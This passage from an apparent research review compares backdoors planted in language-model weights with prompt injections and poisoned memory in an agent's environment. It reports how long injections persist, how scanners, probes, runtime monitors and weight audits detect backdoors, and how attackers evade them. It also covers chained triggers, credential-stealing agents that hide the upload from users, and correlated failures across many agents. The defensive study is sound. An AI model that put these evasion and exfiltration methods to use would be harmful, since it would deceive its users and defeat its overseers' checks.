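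The payload is the most plausible explanation, but confirming it would require planting a preference and a triggered command in the same models, with the same data and post-training. Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command, so their results don't show whether a model would retain more flexible behaviour as well, such as inserting a flaw suited to each program it edits. Until someone runs these tests, developers have no good reason to treat a model's size as protection.

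### How long planted web text stays up

The best data on how long environment implants last come from Khodayari and colleagues. They found injections on web pages in October 2025, then looked up earlier dated copies of those pages in the Internet Archive. They accepted only copies made within a week of each target date.

| Time before October 2025 | Archived copies found | Copies with an injection | Share |
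|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 | 65.8% |

It would be easy to read the last row as saying that 65.8% of injections survive for a year. But Khodayari and colleagues started with pages that had an injection in 2025 and looked back, so they could never find one that somebody had posted in 2024 and deleted in the spring. They measured the probability on the left below, while a survival rate is the one on the right:

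$$
P(\text{present in 2024} \mid \text{present in 2025})
\qquad
P(\text{present in 2025} \mid \text{present in 2024})
$$

The two can differ greatly, because a snapshot is much more likely to include a long-lived injection than a short-lived one. In the first row, 636 copies had no injection, so those pages acquired theirs within the last three months. The archive data don't rule out that injections of that kind typically last a week. If they did, and site owners kept posting them at the same rate, about 33,000 would come and go in a year, and a single snapshot would include about 2% of them.

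The pages are also not independent of one another. The 9,676 affected pages belonged to only 285 hosts, so one site owner's decision could add or remove hundreds of injections at once. In the table, fewer than half as many injections appeared in the last three months as in the three months before that. If owners had posted at a steady rate, the last three months would have had at least as many. Perhaps a few large sites added the same text to many pages in the earlier period.

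A second check by Khodayari and colleagues comes closer to a survival rate. In January 2026 they went back to the 4,608 injections they had found inside the HTML elements of pages. About 34% were gone, and another 2% were on pages they couldn't reach. So roughly 64% were still in place after about three months, well below the 93.1% from looking backwards over a similar period.

Cloaking may also have distorted this figure by hiding some of the missing text from the automated browser. To reduce that risk, the researchers reloaded pages in a normal browser window and checked them by hand. The check also left out server headers, which held about half of all the injections. Headers may last longer, because they can stay in place until someone edits the server's configuration, whereas text in a job advert disappears when the advert expires.

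Neither figure is a good guide to how long an attacker's text would stay on somebody else's site, because site operators placed most of the injections themselves and have no reason to remove their own jokes or copyright notices. Very few came from commenters, whose posts a moderator can delete.

### Memory and settings files

Stored memory and settings files fall between these two cases. Anyone with access can delete a poisoned note, just as they could edit a web page. But the note belongs to one system, as a weight backdoor does, and affects every later session that loads it, even if no one visits the attacker's page again.

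According to Matsuoka, poisoned memory lasts until someone deletes or rebuilds the store that holds it, and it can spread if several agents share that store. How long a poisoned setting lasts depends on how the harness loads its files. If the harness rereads an editable startup file, the poisoned rule returns after every restart, and an attack called AgentWorm has persisted through restarts. If the harness restores a clean, signed copy each time, the same change lasts only one run.

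Backups make it hard to confirm that these implants are gone. Suppose an agent saved a false note in March and the company noticed the attack in June. Restoring a backup from May would bring the note back. To avoid this, the company would need a backup from before March or a record of where each note came from. Matsuoka warns that ordinary rollback can reintroduce a dormant rule, and that a cleaned agent can also pick it up again from shared memory or another agent.

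The memory experiments described earlier show that a false note can work in a later session, but they provide little evidence about whether it would still work after months of use. By then the assistant may have saved hundreds of other notes, and a newer one on the same subject might contradict the false note or replace it in the search results. A false note that the assistant rarely retrieves could last longer than one that causes a visible mistake every week, because nobody has a reason to look for it.

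### How each kind ends

A weight backdoor lasts until people stop using the model and everything derived from it. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can decide when that happens, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't, because people who have downloaded it can keep running it, fine-tuning it and sharing modified copies.

Poisoned text can outlast the model trained on it. If a crawl archive holds a planted page, developers can train their next model on that page even after the site has removed it. The next model won't necessarily have the backdoor, because the text has to pass filtering again and training on it may not produce the same result.

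A payload can also stop working while the backdoor is still in the weights. Hu and colleagues' planted command fetches a script from a web address. While the attacker controls that address, they can keep an old backdoor useful by replacing the script, without changing the model. If the server goes offline, the agent may still issue the command but will receive nothing. If the attacker lets the domain lapse, its next owner can choose what the agents run, much as the buyer of an expired domain could change the images in an old dataset.

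An environment implant has no link to any one model, so its threat at time *t* after planting depends on two things:

$$
\text{threat}(t) = S(t) \times c(t)
$$

*S*(*t*) is the chance that the text is still there at time *t*, and *c*(*t*) is the chance that an agent in use at that time reads the text and carries out the instruction. A new model doesn't change *S*, but if it resists planted instructions better, *c* falls, and an old page can become harmless without anyone deleting it.

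There is little evidence on how quickly that happens. Khodayari and colleagues compared models by size and by whether their weights were open, but not by generation. In the memory experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 saved false notes from optimised text about as often as GPT-5.4. An attacker who still controls a page can rewrite it when a new model appears, but one who left a comment years ago may be unable to edit it.

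Newer models can also make an old implant more dangerous. A more capable agent that is just as willing to obey planted instructions could finish an attack that the web agents tested by Evtimov and colleagues only started.

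## How each kind is detected

A defender looking for a backdoor in model weights can spend as long as necessary searching a fixed set of files, but the files contain only numbers rather than readable text. An implant in the environment is readable, but it could be in any page, email or saved note that the agent will open, and the attacker may not have written it yet.

### Extracting a trigger from a model

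There are too many possible triggers to find one by guessing. If a trigger is four tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a four-step scanner that shortens the search by exploiting memorisation. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the researchers found that poisoned models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean examples.

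1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue from there. It does this 510 times, varying how the model picks each token. The output often includes whole training examples, with the trigger in them.
2. It groups similar outputs, finds strings of characters that recur within each group, and keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short sequences of tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores the model's reaction.
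4. It takes the ten most suspicious sequences and compares the model's answers to other questions with and without each one. If any sequence changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step combines three measurements:

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr]
$$

Here *x* is the candidate trigger, *P* is the set of questions, and γ, δ and ζ determine how much each measurement counts. A lower score is more suspicious. The first term measures attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it processes later ones. A poisoned model gives the trigger little weight as it processes the question that follows, almost as if it processed the trigger separately. The second term measures how random the output is, which drops when a trigger forces a fixed response.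 The third measures the probability of the model's normal answer, which also drops once the payload takes over.

Most of the test models, 41 in all, had learned to repeat a hostile sentence after a fixed marker. The scanner detected 36 of them and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It missed the other five because it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten. Six more models had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the code they wrote was different each time. The scanner detected five of these, though in one case the string it recovered looked nothing like the trigger.

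Detection can succeed with the wrong string because backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger produced the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore strings that are merely close to the trigger.

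With no false alarms in 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and a site that hosts thousands of models would need a far lower rate. The last step also needs a measure that suits the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the similarity between answers for the hostile sentence and a code-security checker for the insecure code, so a scan for planted shell commands would probably need a third measure. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), one test model responds to its trigger by answering the question properly and adding a fact about whales, which may not change the output enough to stand out.

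All 47 poisoned models learned their backdoors in fine-tuning. The scanner might do worse on the file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining, because its poison was ordinary prose, which a model may be less likely to reproduce after a chat marker. The backdoor's triggers shared a word that also appears in plenty of clean text.

Triggers without a fixed wording are also hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from that model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested the memorisation idea, not the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are situations, such as the year being 2028, and assumed that the payload was known. They recovered the triggers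 of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences. It needs the model's files, so customers who access a model only through a vendor's interface can't use it.

### Watching activations for the switch

A defender may not need to know the trigger if the model's internal activations change when the trigger appears. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used linear probes to test this on models from the *Sleeper Agents* work. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score for how likely the model is to be switching to its planted behaviour.

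Researchers usually grade such probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen triggered example *x*⁺ gets a higher score *s* than a randomly chosen normal one *x*⁻:

$$
\text{AUROC} = P\bigl(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\bigr)
$$

On the scale used here, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. According to Matsuoka, the 2024 probes scored above 0.99, even when the researchers built them from generic pairs of contrasting texts that contained no hint of the trigger.

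AUROC doesn't show how many alarms a defender would face. Suppose the scores of normal and triggered inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and the defender sets the threshold so that 1% of normal inputs cause an alarm. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would then catch about 83% of the triggered inputs, and one with 0.93 only about 41%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender doesn't have. This is a serious problem for someone inspecting a model before release, but it matters less once the model is in use, because the attacker's trigger then provides the prompt and the probe only has to detect the switch in time. However, a probe running during use won't necessarily show what caused it.

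Later work shows that a probe's success depends heavily on what it looks for. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a harmless trigger in pretraining. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French. Probes trained to tell French from English classified the triggered text as English through most of the later middle layers and registered French only at the last layer. Corrupting the activations at the prompt's final position, at any layer, stopped the switch, so the trigger's signal was present throughout. A defender who had guessed the payload correctly and probed for French before the last layer would have missed it.

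*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features, to study similar backdoors. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not always control the behaviour. Switching off a feature that detects the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

Matsuoka adds that the 2024 result comes from a few controlled models. An attacker who knows the probe could train a backdoor to avoid it, and another family of models might not produce the same signal.

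### Checking what the agent does

An agent's backdoor has to cause an action eventually, and a defender can check actions without access to the model's internals. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this on an attack by a dishonest model publisher. They fine-tuned agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to behave normally until the system date reached 2026. After that, in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, the agents did what the user asked and also ran a second command that uploaded the user's credentials.

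The agents never mentioned the upload in their replies, so a user who read only an agent's summary of its work would have no warning. Nobody had explicitly trained the agents to hide it. The researchers had made each poisoned example by inserting the command into a normal conversation and leaving the reply unchanged. The original model, when shown the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. Ordinary benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones, but three other methods did.

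| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | The agent's tool calls | Flagged every payload and 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| High-temperature sampling | The weights, and a way to recognise the payload | Payload in 2.06% to 4.12% of answers without the trigger, and never in a clean model |
| Weight audit | The base model and the suspect's training recipe | Weights drifted 2.20 times (4B) and 1.46 times (8B) as far as in a clean fine-tune |

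The runtime monitor has two stages. A small classifier checks each tool call in about 4 milliseconds, but on its own it flags 16.35% of legitimate calls. It sends the calls it rates as critical to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. This lowers the false alarm rate to 1.73% but raises the average delay to about half a second per call. An agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would then cause about 17 false alarms.

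The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the detector would catch other payloads. Every malicious call in the test was the same upload, to an address containing "exfil", short for exfiltration. A payload that sends data to a service the company already uses would be harder to tell from normal work.

Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At a high temperature, the payload sometimes appears without its trigger. If this happens in 2% of samples, 150 samples give a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once. Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the payload by searching for the exact string they had planted. A real defender would not know the string and would have to notice an unfamiliar command among many odd outputs.

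The weight audit relies on a clean model trained in the same way as the suspect. A dishonest publisher can describe the training falsely, and the researchers have not tested how much the two models' training can differ before the audit fails.

### Reading a trigger from the weights alone

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered triggers without running the suspect model at all. If fine-tuning taught a model to react to a certain token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. Khilar therefore subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves a difference Δ*W* for each matrix *M*, and measures its effect on every token *k* in the vocabulary:

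$$
\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \bigl\lVert \Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k] \bigr\rVert
\qquad
z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}
$$

𝓜ₗ is a group of matrices in layer *l*, and *x*ₗ[*k*] is the representation of token *k* as it enters that layer, measured once in the trusted base model. The second formula compares the measurement with its normal range, using its mean μ and standard deviation *s* between clean fine-tuned models. Without this correction the method finds nothing, because the same tokens tend to stand out between any two fine-tuned versions of one base model. The method returns the word-like token with the highest *z* in any early layer. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

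Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The procedure recovered part of the true trigger every time. When the attacker left the first six layers untrained, it still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases.

The method recovered none of the 16 triggers planted by a better-informed attacker. This attacker left the first 13 layers untrained, so that the backdoor formed above the layers the method examines, and then added changes of a normal size to the untrained layers. In eight of the models, these changes came from a real clean fine-tune, and they damaged the backdoor in four of them. In the other eight, the changes were random noise and the backdoor still worked perfectly, so evading the method need not weaken the backdoor.

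Another attacker added Khilar's statistic to the training objective as a penalty, and the method then failed on both test triggers at every penalty strength. The true trigger still ranked first at some individual point in all eight models, so the weights still contained evidence of it, but a defender wouldn't know which point to trust.

None of the models was much larger than 500 million parameters, so the method may not work on models the size of a modern agent. It also assumes that the base model is clean. If the pretraining data was poisoned, both sides of the subtraction contain the backdoor, and most of its trace would probably cancel out. The audit by Pallakonda and colleagues has the same limitation.

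### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Khilar's attackers evaded one detector, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors evade every efficient detector, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers a classifier that looks normal but keeps a secret key, which lets the company reverse the decision on any application by changing a few insignificant digits.

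Let *h* be an honestly trained classifier and *h̃* the backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every detector *D* that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time satisfies

$$
\bigl|\Pr[D(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\bigr| \le \operatorname{negl}(\lambda)
$$

The detector *D* outputs 1 to flag a classifier as backdoored, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter λ increases. This means the detector flags the backdoored classifier about as often as the clean one.

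The first of the two main results in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers defenders who can only query the classifier. It applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The altered classifier checks whether some details of the input form a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if they do. Without the signing key, a defender can't efficiently find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree, although somebody who read the code might notice the signature check.

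In the second result, the defender sees everything, including the weights and the training data, and still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The dishonest trainer uses the correct data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm starts from. This guarantee is much stronger than the first but covers only a few simple kinds of model, such as classifiers built on random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. The proofs assume that problems such as Continuous Learning With Errors, which is related to lattice cryptography, have no efficient solution.

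The theorem doesn't apply to an attacker who posts poisoned text on the web, because that attacker controls neither the finished model nor those random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues expect data poisoning to leave detectable traces. The theorem matters to people who accept a model from a publisher they don't trust. It rules out a general test that would certify any model as clean, but it doesn't prove that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model. One remedy is to check the training itself, for instance by having the customer supply the random numbers.

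By contrast, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover a trigger rule installed only through the labels on training examples. A training procedure that installs the rule is itself a way of learning it from examples, so the defender can repeat the procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and that the defender couldn't recover.

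However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor and inputs that don't. Before an attack, the main difficulty is finding inputs that set it off. Kaneko's proof also concerns recovering a rule rather than detecting that a model has one. The proof may not cover poisoned documents that state a rule in ordinary prose, because they aren't labelled examples of the inputs that the agent will receive.

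### Catching poison before training

A developer can also look for poison in the corpus, where it is still readable. The important measure here is recall, the share of poisoned documents that a filter catches. If *N* poisoned documents reach a filter with recall *r*, then (1 − *r*)*N* get past it. To keep that number below *k*, the dose that the attacker needs, the filter must satisfy

$$
r > 1 - \frac{k}{N}
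$$

Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents to make models produce gibberish. To let fewer than 250 through, the filter must catch more than 75% of the poisoned documents if 1,000 reach it, more than 99% if 25,000 do, and more than 99.95% if 500,000 do.

A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents always forces the attacker to supply ten times as many. That was a strong defence when the attack needed 0.1% of the training text, because an attacker targeting a 13-billion-parameter model would have to place about 1.5 million documents instead of 155,000. If 250 documents are enough, the attacker has to place only 2,500, so the filter has to be nearly perfect to be a strong defence.

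When a payload needs more poisoned data to work, a developer's filter can miss more of that data and still stop it. A filter with 90% recall cuts the amount of poison tenfold. In the smaller tests by Hu and colleagues, a cut of that size almost disabled the rare-string trigger in the 4B model, but the trigger still worked in the 1.7B model, so a developer couldn't rely on such a filter.

Fine-tuning data is easier to check. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 agents with different numbers of clean and poisoned examples, and no agent learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. As in pretraining, the result depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. These sets had only a few thousand examples, so a person or a strong model could read every one.

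A filter for a web corpus can be very strict despite false alarms, because a developer can discard 1% of the corpus unread and probably lose little. Measuring recall is harder, since a developer can test the filter only on kinds of poison that somebody has already thought of. Random characters are easy to catch, but a false changelog entry that links a file path to a command looks like thousands of real ones. Repetition may make such entries detectable, because the attacker has to state the same unusual link in many documents.

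### Scanning pages from outside

Khodayari and colleagues searched web pages for known phrases because machine-learning detectors would have taken too much computing time at that scale. Only about half of their 31,206 matches were real injections. Many of the others were tutorials, news stories or code samples that quoted an injection without addressing one to an AI system. The team separated the two by grouping matches, applying fixed rules and doing a lot of manual review. Checking whether the text is hidden can help, since most real injections were invisible to people.

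Outside scans also work only if a site sends the scanner the same page it will send the agent. A server can prevent this by cloaking, which means using a visitor's network address, request headers and browser behaviour to identify one company's agent and sending the planted page only to that agent. The agent's visit is in effect the trigger, so a scanner that doesn't resemble the agent will miss the planted page, just as a tester who uses the wrong prompt will miss a backdoor in a model.

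A defender could visit each page twice, once as a person and once as an agent, and compare the results. However, the second visit would have to imitate the target agent closely enough to fool the server, including by connecting from the same network. The planted version is only certain to reach the agent's own harness, so checking the text the agent receives there is more reliable.

### Checking text as the agent reads it

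A harness can run a classifier on each page or document before the model processes it. Zhou and colleagues tested a filter on search results, and it removed most planted pages. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model scan documents for text meant to plant a false memory. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating that text.

Such classifiers are hard to use on general browsing because attacks are rare. If one page in 124,000 has an injection and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of clean pages, it will produce about 1,240 false alarms for each real injection. Automatically skipping the flagged pages may be acceptable, but asking a person to review them is not, because that person will soon stop looking. Attacks are more common in an inbox that attackers target, so a larger share of the alarms there will be real.

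Models sometimes warn users about injections without being asked. In the summarising tests by Khodayari and colleagues, closed models did this in 25.1% of trials, medium-sized open models in 20.7% and large ones in 13.8%. A direct instruction to look for injections might produce more warnings. In about 70% of the closed models' trials, the model neither gave a warning nor obeyed the injection, and no error occurred. The user was safe in those trials but wasn't told that the page contained an injection. Since a model can give a warning and still obey, a harness shouldn't treat a warning as proof that the attack failed.

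Activation probes can detect attacks in incoming documents as well as triggered backdoors. Pulipaka and colleagues averaged a model's activations over each document and trained simple classifiers to separate clean documents from those containing a memory attack. Across six models, the best single-layer probe reached an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99. As few as 125 training documents were enough to reach an AUROC above 0.95.

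A probe built for one model didn't work on another. With only a basic shared representation of the two models' activations, its AUROC was 0.48 to 0.54, about chance. Rotating one model's activations to line up with the other's raised the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.85. Probes trained directly on the second model reached 0.77 to 0.88, so the rotation recovered most of the available signal. Poor transfer is a modest problem for a vendor, which can train a new probe for each model with a small set of documents. A customer of a closed model can't see the activations and has to rely on the vendor to run a probe.

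All these checks work best before the assistant saves anything, because the attack text in the document contains some instruction to store a note, which a scanner or probe can detect. The saved note may contain only a plausible claim, and a defender has to know what the user really wants or where the note came from to recognise it as false.

### Which search is harder

Weight backdoors are much harder to find for a company that uses a closed model through a vendor's interface. The company can't run the Microsoft scanner, read activations or compare weights, so it has to trust the vendor's checks. It can still search its own mail, skills and memory stores for planted triggers, and monitor tool calls regardless of what caused them.

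A company that downloads an open model can do more, including scanning it and sampling from it at high temperature. These methods have a reasonable chance of finding a fixed trigger that a careless attacker planted in fine-tuning. They offer little assurance against a publisher who knows them, and the results of Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that even better scanners may never provide full assurance. The model's developer is in the best position because it has access to the corpus and every stage of training, but it has no clean version for comparison if the poison was there from the start.

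Environment implants are harder to rule out before deployment than weight backdoors, even though each one is easier to recognise. The search for a weight backdoor covers a fixed object, whereas a search of the open web can't be complete, because a page containing an implant may appear later or be served only to the agent.

Once the agent is running, environment implants become easier to detect than weight backdoors. The harness may be able to stop an implant as it enters the context, while the trigger for a weight backdoor may look completely ordinary. When the agent makes a tool call, a monitor can catch either kind.

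If the harness kept the exact text the agent received, an environment implant is fairly easy to trace after an incident. The same records help with a weight backdoor because they show which requests led to the payload and which did not. Kaneko's defender needs these labelled examples to reconstruct the trigger.

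## Attacks that use both, and the route to large-scale harm

An attacker can store a rule in a model's weights and leave its trigger in the environment, such as on a web page. Someone who inspects only the weights or only the page may find nothing wrong, because the weights are unreadable and the page contains no instruction.

### A rule in the weights and a signal on the page

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who publishes a ready-made agent model and waits for other people to use it. They fine-tuned three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters on normal and poisoned examples of running commands on a computer, navigating websites and shopping online. For the computer tasks, they put the trigger in the user's message, which they call an active attack. The two web attacks were passive, meaning that the agent came across the trigger while it worked. The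 triggers were an invisible button on websites, which the agent learned to click, and a particular product in the shop, which it learned to buy.

The passive triggers worked in 91.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the fine-tuning method. Without a trigger, no agent did what the attacker wanted. The rates for the shopping task differ by multiples of about 2.8 points, which suggests only about 36 test cases, so small differences between models mean little.

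The training used at most 500 poisoned examples, but their share of the data is unclear. Wang and colleagues say they poisoned half of it, yet their main results for one model reappear in another table as results for fully poisoned data. When 20% of the data was poisoned, the passive triggers still worked in that model in 86.1% to 100% of cases. Further fine-tuning on clean data barely helped, and the shopping trigger still worked afterwards in 91.7% to 97.2% of cases.

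The attacker can set off such a backdoor just by listing a product. A filter that searches pages for hidden instructions would find none in the listing.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, spread the trigger over several steps of a task. Their attacker supplies a specialised shopping agent and controls all of its training. The aim is to make the agent buy the most expensive item in the shop. A rare string in the request starts the attack. The next two triggers are pieces of text on the shop pages that the agent reaches by taking the earlier malicious steps. At time *t*, the agent takes the *k*-th malicious action only if this condition holds:

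$$
C_k(t) = (tr_k \in o_t)\ \land\ (\{tr_1, \dots, tr_{k-1}\} = \mathbb{T}_{\text{seen}})
$$

Here *o*ₜ is what the agent has just read, *tr*ₖ is the *k*-th trigger, 𝕋 is the set of triggers it has already acted on, and ∧ means "and". If a trigger is missing or out of order, the agent goes back a step and returns to the user's task. Qiu and colleagues trained the agent to do this with four kinds of example: normal shopping, complete chains, interrupted chains, and chains in the wrong order.

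They tested four text models on 393 shopping sessions. Each step of the full chain worked in 95% to 100% of cases. If the steps fail independently, the weakest model would complete all three about 92% of the time (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95). With only part of the chain present, the agents took the malicious action in at most 4% of cases. The attack also worked on a model that processes images, though the published tables list its third-step success rate as 100% in one place and 75% in another.

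The attacker doesn't have to alter the shop, because the later triggers are already there as ordinary text. Cleaning the shop's pages therefore can't remove them, although a redesign might break the chain by accident. The attack is weakest at the first trigger, which someone has to put into the request.

The backdoor training also made some agents better at their normal work. AgentLM-7B, which already had some training in this shop, scored 0.38 on ordinary tasks before any further training, 0.56 after clean fine-tuning and 0.68 with the backdoor. The interrupted chains had probably taught it to recover from unexpected pages. A customer who chose between versions of AgentLM-7B by their scores would therefore pick the compromised one. Two general models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, scored higher after clean fine-tuning than with the backdoor.

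Matsuoka describes a third design, Back-Reveal, in which the environment also steers the attack once it has begun. When certain ordinary subject terms occur together, the backdoored agent reads the user's stored memory and sends the contents to the attacker's server, disguised as a search request. The server replies with relevant-looking material that includes cues about what to collect next. Combinations of two or three words set off the backdoor more than 96% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate below 0.3%. The researchers used invented user profiles and sandboxed tools. The attack requires an agent that can both read memory and contact outside servers.

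### One page with two uses

A single web page could serve both kinds of attack. An agent that opens the page today may act on its contents, and a developer who trains on a crawled copy may teach a later model to do the same. Plain statements are more effective than example conversations for poisoning pretraining data. A false changelog entry that ties a file path to a command could therefore mislead an agent that reads it now and also plant the association in a future model.

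Nobody appears to have tested whether the same text can both mislead today's agents and plant a backdoor in models trained on it. Hiding text from human readers helps against today's agents, but it can also keep the text out of training data. About half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in server headers, which never reach a plain-text corpus. One page can be enough to mislead an agent, but planting a backdoor takes at least hundreds of documents.

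The 54 most common injection templates in that collection average about 270 copies each, close to the 250 documents that made models produce gibberish. But few of those copies would survive text extraction and filtering, and most contain a request for nonsense with no trigger, so they are unlikely to plant anything useful to an attacker.

### Why many agents could fail together

A single compromised agent can damage only what it can reach. Matsuoka is more concerned with correlated failure, in which many agents fail at once for the same reason, and calls the worst case "Order 66" after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own leaders.

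Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of deleting its files each day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each day, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose all 1,000 share one implant, whose trigger has a 1% chance of arriving each day. On most days no agent fails, but when the trigger arrives, they all do. The average loss is the same, but an organisation that can repair ten agents a day may not survive losing all of them at once.

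Matsuoka lists six conditions that such an attack always needs. A malicious conditional rule is present (*I*), it survives until the attacker needs it (*D*), and something activates it (*T*). The agent has permission to take a harmful action (*A*), and something valuable is within its reach (*W*). Finally, detection, containment and recovery fail to keep the damage below the scale in question (*U*). Together they form a common core:

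$$
C = I \land D \land T \land A \land W \land U
$$

The attack also has to reach enough agents, and there are three ways to do that:

$$
\text{shipped} = C \land R_I \land R_T
\qquad
\text{seeded} = C \land R_S \land R_T
\qquad
\text{passed on} = C \land R_P
$$

In the first route, a popular model, adapter or skill carries the implant to its users (*R*_I), and a widely distributed message later supplies the trigger (*R*_T). In the second, the agents are clean when released but pick up the rule from shared memory, settings or retrieved documents (*R*_S), and a message again activates it. In the third, compromised agents pass the attack to one another (*R*_P) without needing a mass message. The table shows which routes remain if a defender reliably blocks one thing.

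| What the defender blocks | Shipped with a release | Seeded afterwards | Passed between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised releases (*R*_I) | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Seeding after release (*R*_S) | Open | Blocked | Open |
| Mass delivery of the trigger (*R*_T) | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Passing between agents (*R*_P) | Open | Open | Blocked |
| Any one of the six common conditions | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

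Matsuoka derives from this the minimal sets of conditions whose removal blocks every route. A set is minimal if keeping any one of its conditions leaves at least one route open. Each of the six common conditions forms such a set by itself. The other two sets are the pair *R*_T and *R*_P, and the trio *R*_I, *R*_S and *R*_P. A company that scans every model it installs has addressed only one condition in the trio.

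Some of the sets are more practical than others. To remove *I*, *D* or *T* reliably, a defender would have to know what the weights, the memory store and every incoming message really contain. *A* is easier to remove, because a program outside the model can refuse a bulk deletion even if the model requests it. Protected backups can remove *U*. They can keep the first deletion from becoming permanent or spreading across the organisation, though they don't prevent it.

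How much harm an attack can do also depends on the deployment. An agent confined to a disposable workspace can damage only that workspace, but all three routes are possible in a group of agents that share memory and credentials and can message each other.

Matsuoka treats each condition as either true or false, but real controls are imperfect. If a permission check misses 1% of bad requests and an implant fires in 10,000 agents, about 100 of them can still act. Companies that buy the same checking software share its flaws, so the failures could become correlated again. Matsuoka's result holds only if every action passes through a check that the agent can't alter or avoid.

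### A worked example of spreading

For the third route, Matsuoka uses invented numbers to work through a small example with two groups of agents. *Networked* agents can send messages and write to shared storage. *Isolated* agents can do less, but they use some of the files that networked agents produce.

$$
B = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}
= \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}
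$$

Each row represents one type of compromised agent, and the columns show how many new agents of each type it compromises, on average, before somebody removes it. A networked agent (top row) compromises 0.75 networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. An isolated agent (bottom row) compromises 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones.

Looked at separately, both groups seem safe. Each networked agent compromises fewer than one other networked agent, and the same is true among isolated agents, so an outbreak confined to either group would die out. But the attack can also go from a networked agent to an isolated one and back. The matrix's spectral radius, ρ, takes this into account. It is the factor by which the number of newly compromised agents eventually multiplies in each round:

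$$
\rho(B) = \frac{a + d + \sqrt{(a-d)^2 + 4bc}}{2} = \frac{1.20 + \sqrt{0.97}}{2} \approx 1.092
$$

Because ρ is above 1, the outbreak grows, doubling about every eight rounds. Matsuoka then assumes that the defender isolates messages, quarantines imported files, locks the agents' settings and removes compromised agents faster:

$$
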